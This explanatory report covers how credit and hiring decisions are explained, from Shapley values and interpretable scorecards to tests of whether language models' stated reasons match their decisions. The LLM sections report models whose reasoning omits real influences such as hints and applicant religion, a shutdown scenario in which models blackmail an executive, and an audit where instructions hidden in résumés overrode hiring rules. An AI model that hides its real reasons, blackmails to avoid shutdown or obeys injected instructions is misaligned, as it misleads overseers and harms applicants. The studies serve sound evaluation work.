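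The interventional version uses the model to score combinations of facts that rarely occur together, such as a very low income and a very large mortgage. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that many of these invented cases can lie well outside the model's training data. A linear model scores them predictably, but an opaque model may produce almost any output, which still goes into the average. The conditional version avoids such cases but needs an additional model of how the facts are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices introduce serious issues.

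Shapley values can mislead even when the facts are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with two yes/no facts. If the first is "yes", the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a case with two "yes" answers, the first fact alone is a sufficient reason for the output, and the second is irrelevant. Yet the first fact gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. Learning the first fact raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is already known, so the two effects cancel out. Zero is the correct average change, but it doesn't mean that the first fact played no part. The paper proposes replacing the expected output in the formula with a measure based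 on sufficient reasons.

Retraining a model can also change which features rank as most important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect the trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, each can rank first in about half of the retrained versions, with the same data and method. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but it reports ties between interchangeable features. These results concern importance across a whole dataset, whereas a notice of reasons is about one person. The average also describes several models, at most one of which made the decision.

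Different methods also often disagree about a single prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled way that they resolved them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference population and the treatment of missing facts. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state these choices. For the applicant above, that would mean stating that −3.2 is relative to all applicants, 80% of whom had clean records.

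### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Some of these problems disappear if the lender uses a model that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models.

The argument begins with the premise that a simple explanation could replace a black-box model if it reproduced the model perfectly. An explanation that cannot replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, people have no way of knowing whether theirs is among the other 10%.

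Rudin's next premise is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a tool that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin's point concerns which information the calculation uses and does not settle whether the scores are fair.

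Explanations can also give too little information to be useful. Heat maps that show which parts of a photograph a neural network relied on can look nearly the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they reveal little about why the network chose one over the other.

Two further premises are about the people who use the model. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. The judge is supposed to take it into account separately, but a judge who cannot see the formula may not know it was left out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

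The last premise is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table. Rudin derives a possible rule from this premise, which is that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

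The premise about approximation applies only to simplified copies of a model. If the smallest change that would reverse a decision is found by running the model itself, it is true of that model, however opaque the model is. Rudin replies that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that the data leaves out circumstances that matter. This is a fair objection to a letter that names only one change. With the whole card, an applicant could choose between saving a month's income and waiting a year for a clean record.

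The COMPAS example is also partly about secrecy. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. Companies have a commercial reason to keep such models secret, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this.

Another objection is that people will game a model they can understand. In Lipton's credit-scoring example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no more able to repay. Rudin answers that a score that can be gamed this way is badly designed, and that people should have to become more likely to repay in order to improve their score. That is a good aim, but a lender may have to give up some useful predictors to achieve it.

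### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin draws evidence from several fields. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models, spotting errors in the data and correcting them.

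Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. The argument depends on that condition, and finding the readable model can be hard. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a logistic regression, as the invented lender did, often produces an inaccurate scorecard, and recommends software that searches directly for the best whole-number points.

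Later work on loans suggests that constraining a model can make its predictions worse, but only slightly. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, compares two versions of XGBoost, a widely used method that builds an ensemble of trees one after another, on LendingClub data. One version was free to find any pattern. The other had to follow rules such as never predicting a higher risk because of a higher income. The constrained version was less accurate only in the second decimal place. However, it pulled predictions towards the average, so some safe borrowers looked riskier and some who later defaulted looked safer. It was also still a large ensemble that nobody could work through by hand, so the comparison shows the effect of sensible constraints but not how much worse a fully readable model would predict.

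Gadzinski and Castello point out that even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a lender with many loans. They therefore used opaque models to improve a simple one. They began with a very simple decision tree for UK short-term loans, in which every question can end the process. They then trained neural networks on the same facts, plotted the patterns the networks had found, and chose by hand which branches to add to the tree. This significantly improved the tree's accuracy, and it could still be read from top to bottom.

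Together, these results support building a readable model first and measuring what a more complex one would add. They do not show that the difference will be negligible for every lender.

### Testing an explanation without asking anyone

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the decision. It is separate from how convincing the explanation sounds and from whether the decision was right, so a faithful explanation may reveal a poor rule. The definition applies equally to a bar chart of Shapley values and to the reasons an LLM writes for its own decision. A scorecard's points are automatically faithful because they are the calculation that produces the decision.

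For other models, researchers need indirect tests. In a deletion test, a program removes facts in the order of importance given by the explanation and measures how quickly the output changes. On the scorecard, replacing the missed payment with the average answer moves the score from 5 to 8.2. If an explanation wrongly ranked home ownership first, replacing that answer would move the score only to 5.4. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure how fast the model becomes uncertain as facts are removed, and also run the test in reverse by adding facts back. Deletion tests share a weakness with the interventional Shapley values, since removing facts can create cases unlike any in the model's training data.

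An explanation is stable if it changes little when the case changes slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure this by dividing the change in the attributions by the change in the model's output, so an explanation scores badly if it changes a lot while the output hardly changes.

Sparsity is how far an explanation concentrates on a few facts. A common measure is the sum of the attributions' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With five facts, it ranges from 1, when one fact has all the attribution, to about 2.24, when all five have equal amounts. For the applicant's attributions, it is 1.74.

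These measures can conflict. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, and the sparsest was also the least stable.

### What people do with a model they can read

Simulatability concerns how well people can predict a model's output, so testing it requires human participants. There is no standard method, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Some researchers measure the error in participants' estimates of a model's output, while others set multiple-choice questions.

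*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments, four online studies with 3,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights as well as its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

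In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

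The last apartment was chosen so that the model would greatly overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments, this time before they saw the model. Unlike before, those who saw the model's weights corrected its mistake as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, so they ran another experiment with 800 people and warned half of them that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no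 significant difference among those who were warned.

Seeing the weights therefore helped people predict the model's output but did not help them notice when it was wrong, and sometimes made errors harder to notice. The participants were members of the public and the models were all linear regressions of apartment prices, so loan officers might behave differently. Lenders could easily try the remedies by having officers record a view before seeing the score and having the software flag unusual applications.

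Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud detection software company Feedzai, studied a setting closer to a bank's. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets on credit, fraud and other risks. In each review, they saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, all in the same layout.

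None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from a 24% fall to a 19% rise. All could be due to chance, though a modest benefit or harm remains possible. With conditional Shapley values, however, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% greater than with the score alone, and two other versions had effects nearly as large.

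The automatic measures predicted these reactions poorly. Explanations that scored better on faithfulness or stability were not clearer to participants, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such measures to check an explanation against the model, and running separate studies to test whether it helps the people who use it.

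## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decision

An LLM that refuses the invented applicant a loan can also write the explanation, for example that the missed payment and the lack of savings make the loan too risky. Because the LLM made the decision itself, there are no scorecard points to check this explanation against, as there would be if it had only put a scorecard's result into words. The reasons may sound just as convincing whether or not they had anything to do with the refusal.

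When a language model states its reasons after its decision, it is continuing a text that already contains the word "refuse". A missed payment is a plausible reason for almost any refusal, so the model is likely to cite it even if it barely affected the scores for "approve" and "refuse". The model can draw on numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but ordinary training does not check the stated reasons against those numbers, because human raters and automatic checks normally assess only the text.

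Reasoning written before the verdict is more closely connected to it, because it feeds into the verdict, but the model can still draw on the applicant's file directly. The applicant's name could affect the verdict, or affect what reasoning the model writes, without appearing in that reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) showed that models can do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text they write. Meaningless filler before the answer, such as a fixed list of animal names, raised some leading models' accuracy on arithmetic and code puzzles by up to 13 percentage points.

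A model's stated reasons can therefore omit something that changed its decision, or include something that had no effect on it. Researchers have developed several tests for these faults.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the decision. A lender could run a set of applications twice, adding the sentence "The branch manager expects this one to be refused" the second time. If refusals rise but the stated reasons cover only payments and savings, a cause of the decisions is missing from them.

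Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that a biased prompt could change an LLM's answers while its step-by-step explanations never mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models also used hints without mentioning them.

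Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a newer version of the test on 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and were also given evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leanings. It came either in the user's message or through a tool call, which is how an LLM receives a document it has looked up. Another LLM then judged whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

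In all 15 models, answers that matched the user's leanings came with such a statement less often when the evidence was raw, and also less often when it came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

The study does not show that the evidence changed each of these answers. About half of them matched the user's leanings, but each question appeared with both leanings, so a model that always took the same side would also match half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm side without the evidence. The result matters for lending because an LLM assessing applications may well receive bank statements and letters through tools and have to draw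 its own inferences from them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find facts that influenced a model's decisions about people but that its reasoning rarely or never mentioned. An LLM read a few applications and proposed facts that might affect the outcome. For each fact, a program produced two versions of many applications, one that emphasised the fact and one that removed or reversed it, and the model under test decided both. The study counted a fact as an influence if significantly more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other, and counted that influence as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

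The study tested seven models from 2025 and found such influences in all of them. On synthetic loan applications, five of the seven approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Two approved formally written applications 3.3 to 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the reasoning treated the same debt ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

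If a model's decisions also vary from run to run, some of these pairs would have flipped without the added sentence, and in those cases there was no religious influence for the reasoning to omit. The citation rate may therefore somewhat overstate how often the reasoning left out a real influence. The lopsided totals still show an influence that someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed.

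An explanation can mention a fact and still misstate how it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations commented on applicants' demographics far more often than the other models' did, and in loan cases called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counted such remarks as citing demographics, whether or not the disclaimer was true.

### Predicting the next decision

Stronger models are less easily swayed by hints, so the hint test finds fewer problems even if their explanations are no more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the simulatability test to LLMs, measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions.

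A predictor sees a case, the model's decision and a second case that differs in one or two facts. It predicts the decision on the second case, first without the model's reasons and then with them. For the loan applicant, reasons that blame the missed payment suggest that a clean record would bring approval. If the model refuses the applicant even with a clean record, the reasons were misleading. The measure is:

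gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasons and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, meaning the reasons eliminate 30% of its errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business, income and moral dilemmas. Five LLMs tried to predict the models' decisions. Every model's reasons improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. However, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

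Randomness explains part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's answers varied enough between runs that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every case could achieve a gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

The study also replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had reached the same decision. For the leading models in each family, their own explanations gave an average gain of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes gave 28% to 33%. An outsider could therefore have worked out most of the useful information from the case and the decision. The remaining difference of 2 to 4 percentage points was consistent across families, which suggests that models have some access to the basis of their own decisions.

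Because the predictors were all LLMs, these results do not show that a loan officer would benefit as much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no general-knowledge question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved their predictions and those of two LLM judges, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. For these judges, explanations written after the answer were as useful as reasoning written before it. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and answering general-knowledge questions is quite different from assessing a credit file.

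### Checking stated reasons against SHAP

Another approach is to measure which facts affect the LLM's output and compare them with the facts it names. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, did this with about 396,000 LendingClub loans. They trained LightGBM, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest. They also gave three small LLMs the same 21 facts about each test loan in a prompt, without training them on the loan data or showing them examples. Each LLM returned a probability of repayment and a short explanation.

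| Method, from worst to best | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| LightGBM and Gemma combined | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| LightGBM alone | 0.73 | 0.91 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. PR-AUC summarises how reliably the loans a model ranks as safest are repaid. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of 0.80 because borrowers repaid 80% of the loans. All three LLMs did better than chance but worse than LightGBM, and adding the best LLM to LightGBM made its predictions worse.

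The researchers then estimated SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model runs per loan, or 110,000 for each LLM. All the models relied on broadly similar facts, including LendingClub's own risk grade and the borrower's income. LightGBM gave most weight to the detailed sub-grade, whereas the LLMs relied most on the broader grade. The grade and sub-grade overlap almost completely, so this difference may mean little. Loan length was the third most important fact for LightGBM but had hardly any effect on the LLMs. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered all three LLMs' estimates.

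AlMarri and colleagues obtained the stated reasons by asking each LLM whether a given fact has a positive, negative or neutral effect on an application. They report how the answers compared with SHAP values for two facts. For the sub-grade, all three LLMs' answers agreed with their SHAP values. All three answered that a higher ratio of debt to income counts against the borrower, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment.

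One clear mismatch in six comparisons is weak support for the claim in the paper's summary that the explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP. The LLM was also asked about each fact in general, without seeing an application, so its answers were closer to general claims about lending than to reasons for a particular decision. SHAP is an imperfect standard too, because it scores invented combinations of facts, and here it used only four random orderings per loan. The study does show that an LLM can give a sensible account of how debt affects risk and then score loans in a way that contradicts it. Establishing how often this happens, especially in larger and newer models, would take a much broader comparison.

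### Rerunning the reasoning

Resampling tests which sentences in the written reasoning affect the decision. A program cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, has the model write the rest many times and records the decisions. It then does the same from just after the sentence. If 50% of the continuations that start before "The missed payment is recent" end in refusal, and 70% of those that start after it do, the sentence raises the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points.

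Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning once may not remove the idea, because the model can make the same point again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples the reasoning until the idea stays out. The paper applies this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. The reasoning of the four models tested included sentences about their own survival, which a reader could easily have taken for the motive, but removing that idea completely made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

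Unnecessary steps seem to be common in ordinary tasks too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of reasoning steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, the share was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. But an unnecessary step can still be a true reason. An applicant with all 11 points on the scorecard would still pass after losing any one of the five "yes" answers, yet all five count towards the score. Reasoning whose steps are necessary can also omit influences on the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned influences on loan decisions in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model that was not trained to reason before answering.

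Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint affects a model's answer. Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which tends to signal second thoughts, also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. The hint had slightly influenced many small choices, so a reader often could not have identified any single sentence as false.

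The same paper's résumé study looks for this effect in hiring. Qwen3-8B, another small model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers varied only the name on each résumé, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They first ran every prompt 100 times and kept eight cases with mixed results, because resampling reveals little if the model always gives the same answer. In those cases, the model chose an interview 46% of the time on average. For each résumé and name variant, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, reran the model once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect.

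Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. Strengths irrelevant to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often hurt the candidate too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

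The model's reasoning in such hiring tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. But sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

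This suggests that the written reasons had a large influence on the decision. They did not explain why the model raised overqualification more often for one candidate than for another with the same résumé. A recruiter who read one candidate's reasons could agree with every sentence and never notice the effect of the name. The finding comes from one small model and eight cases chosen because they were close, so the size of the effect may be very different for other models and cases.

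### Checking stated reasons against the documents

Even without access to the model's reasoning, an employer can compare its stated reasons with the résumé and the hiring rules. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this in *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of four models with downloadable weights. They used 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. Each job had one qualified candidate, and the other résumés were copies of that candidate's résumé with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added.

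The first part of the audit, with 16,800 evaluations, tested whether the models' judgements depended on candidates' qualifications. Scores out of 100 usually did. When three required qualifications were missing, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Shortlisting decisions were less sensitive to missing qualifications. For the software engineer job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time.

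The models also went through the qualifications one at a time. When required evidence was missing, they noticed between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time. An itemised list of reasons can therefore credit a candidate with skills that the résumé does not show. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second. Changing the names had no significant overall effect, except in Nemotron-3-Ultra with names associated with different ethnic groups in the US.

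In the second part, a user without authority to do so told the system to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65% of the time. Adding instructions about who could change the rule reduced this to 6%. Marking which text came from the user as well reduced it to about 1%. Instructions hidden in the résumé often worked on three of the four models when the prompt had no protection.

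Roy and colleagues conclude that decisions and justifications often diverge. Their examples include a rejection whose explanation supports shortlisting, and a case in which the reasons changed but the decision did not. But the second kind of case was rare in their data. They examined 2,191 comparisons in which the original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and all 93 had new problems in their justifications. Of the 2,098 decisions that did not change, only 8 had new problems.

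The result for the reversed decisions is nearly inevitable, because if the résumé and the rules require rejection, the model can justify shortlisting only by misstating one of them or by saying that it followed an unauthorised request. In one example, the model changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to match. The decision and the reasons then agreed with each other but contradicted the résumé, so a reviewer would need the résumé to spot the error. The audit also cannot detect reasons that fit the résumé and the rules but omit the deciding factor, as in the résumé study above.

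### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these numbers in Qwen3-235B. The classifiers recovered information about the correct answer from positions that held only filler, although the model may not have used it.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) describes a method that translates each layer's activity into words as the model writes, and uses the result to detect where the model's reasoning becomes unfaithful. A lender could use a tool like this to flag suspect reasoning for review, but it would not give a refused applicant a reliable list of reasons. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a lender using a closed model through a vendor would not normally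 have.

### Whether human reasons are any better

Loan officers and recruiters also partly invent their reasons after the fact. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment, much like the hint test, in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that position had any effect.

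Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour as an observer would, by naming something that would plausibly cause it. The LLM explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were similar in this respect, since another model's explanation was nearly as useful. Unstated factors also influence human decisions. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments that found discrimination by recruiters in the US and India.

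This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an LLM's reasons as rationalisation but accepts a loan officer's. It does not show that an LLM's reasons explain its decision as well as a scorecard's points do, since those points are the actual calculation. Giving reasons can also constrain what a person does next. If an officer refuses one applicant over a missed payment and then approves another who also missed one, colleagues can ask why, and the officer has to justify the difference. An LLM normally carries nothing over from one application to the next unless its operator supplies the earlier case.

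A loan officer's unstated preferences affect only the applicants that officer sees, whereas a single model can make decisions for many lenders. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that a shift of 3% to 5% could affect tens of thousands of decisions when models are used at scale. But a lender can also run the same file through an LLM 500 times and change only the name, which it can't do with a loan officer. Such tests may make an LLM's hidden influences easier to find than a person's.

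## What it means for a decision model to be predictable

People can mean quite different things when they call a decision model predictable. The invented scorecard always gives the same file the same answer, and an applicant who has the card can work out the result before applying. But the lender can't work out from either fact how many of its borrowers will repay.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, lists predictability separately from robustness, reliability and explainability. It also defines a "prediction" as the primary output of an AI system, which need not concern the future. A lender may want to predict either what the model will output or what the borrower will do. The model is certain to refuse the applicant with 5 points, who has an estimated 82% chance of repaying.

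A model can be fully predictable and still be bad at predicting what people will do. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) fitted linear models to eight US datasets on rearrest and missed court dates. Anyone with the weights could compute every output, yet the models misclassified 32% to 38% of new cases, compared with about half for guessing.

It helps to separate five properties. Only the last depends on how people behave after the decision.

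| Property | What it requires | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same case gets the same decision | Flip rate between two runs |
| Invariance | Changes that should not matter leave the decision alone | Flip rate between original and altered cases |
| Monotonicity | Changes that should matter act in a known direction | Share of comparable pairs in the wrong order |
| Forecastability | An outsider can tell the decision in advance | Accuracy of forecasts, compared with guessing |
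| Reliability on new cases | Error rates and probabilities hold for new people | Error rate and calibration error |

### Repeated runs and irrelevant changes

To measure repeatability, a lender runs a set of cases twice and counts the changes:

flip rate = cases whose two decisions differ / all cases

It can also run a single case many times. If B runs produce B₁ approvals and B₀ refusals, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is:

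2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

Suppose a system approves the same application in 90 of 100 runs and refuses it in the other 10. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of runs, 90 × 10 = 900 contain one approval and one refusal, so the decisions differ in 18% of pairs. Only 10% of runs depart from the usual answer, so anyone who reports a figure needs to state which of the two it is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines self-consistency as 1 minus the share of pairs that disagree, so self-consistency here is 82%. The paper applies this measure to models trained on different samples, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated runs.

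An average flip rate does not show how the variation is spread across applicants. A rate of 5% could mean that every applicant gets their usual decision about 97% of the time. It could also mean that 90% of applicants always get their usual decision, while the other 10% get either decision with equal probability.

As long as a scorecard, regression or tree is left unchanged, it does the same calculation whenever it gets the same inputs, so its decision doesn't change and its flip rate is zero. An LLM can give different decisions on the same prompt.

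Invariance uses the same formula, but the second run contains an altered version of each case, for example with a different name. The flip rate includes changes that cancel out in the approval rate. If an alteration changes 50 of 1,000 decisions from rejection to approval and another 50 from approval to rejection, the approval rate stays the same, but the flip rate is 10%. If the system also varies between identical runs, the lender has to compare this flip rate with the one from identical runs before attributing the changes to the alteration.

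A scorecard uses only the items listed on it, so the applicant's name and the order of the sentences in their letter have no effect. Facts that should matter, such as a signed contract for a better job, also have no effect if they aren't listed. Another problem is that scores jump at cut-offs. An applicant whose only other points are for a clean record scores 6 if their debts are 34.9% of income and 4 if they are 35.1%. Decision trees have a similar jump at every split. In a regression that uses the debt-to-income ratio itself, the same difference changes the probability only slightly, but that can still reverse the decision for somebody close to the threshold.

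### Changes that should matter

A model is monotone if improving a fact never makes the result worse. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) tests this with pairs of cases. In the usual version, a pair is comparable if one case is better on the fact in question and the two are otherwise identical. The measure is then:

violation rate = comparable pairs in which the better case gets the worse result / all comparable pairs

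In a stronger version, the other facts can differ in any way. Few lenders would want a card that meets this version. The invented card does not, because an applicant with only savings scores 1, while one with only a clean payment record scores 4.

The card meets the usual version of the requirement because no "yes" answer loses points. Checking the signs of its five point values confirms this for all 32 possible applicants, and checking the signs of a regression's weights works the same way. A decision tree has no such signs to check. If a few borrowers with three missed payments happened to repay, a tree trained on their records can rank such borrowers above those with one missed payment. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) describes an early method that looks for this by comparing every pair of branches. For an opaque model, a tester can usually only sample pairs of applicants,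 and finding no violations does not prove that none exist.

Checking one fact at a time can miss a bad incentive. Suppose a scorecard deducts 3 points for a payment 30 to 59 days late, but only 2 for one 60 to 89 days late. Both deductions correctly lower the score, but a borrower who is 40 days late would gain a point by waiting another three weeks. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) warns that customers may delay payment for this reason, and proposes also comparing related facts with each other.

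As in the earlier LendingClub comparison, forcing an ensemble of trees to be monotone usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained ensembles on five public credit datasets. The constraints lowered ROC-AUC, the ranking measure, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to about 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and was greatest on smaller datasets with many constrained facts. However, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that monotonicity guarantees neither calibration nor fairness. For example, a card can reward every improvement and still overstate every applicant's chance of repaying.

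### Forecasting the decision

How well an outsider can forecast a model's decisions depends on what the outsider knows. An applicant who has the lender's scorecard can forecast every decision, but if the lender keeps it secret, the applicant may do little better than guess. The same is true of regressions and decision trees.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of predictability, because someone who always forecasts approval is right 80% of the time about a lender that approves 80% of applicants. The gain used earlier to test explanations corrects for this. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time about this lender has a gain of 75%, because they avoid three quarters of the errors they would make by always forecasting approval.

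How consistently a system repeats its decisions limits how accurately anyone can forecast them. If a system approves a case in 90% of independent runs, nobody can forecast its decision on that case with more than 90% accuracy. But even if a neural network repeats its decisions exactly, there may be no way to forecast them without running it.

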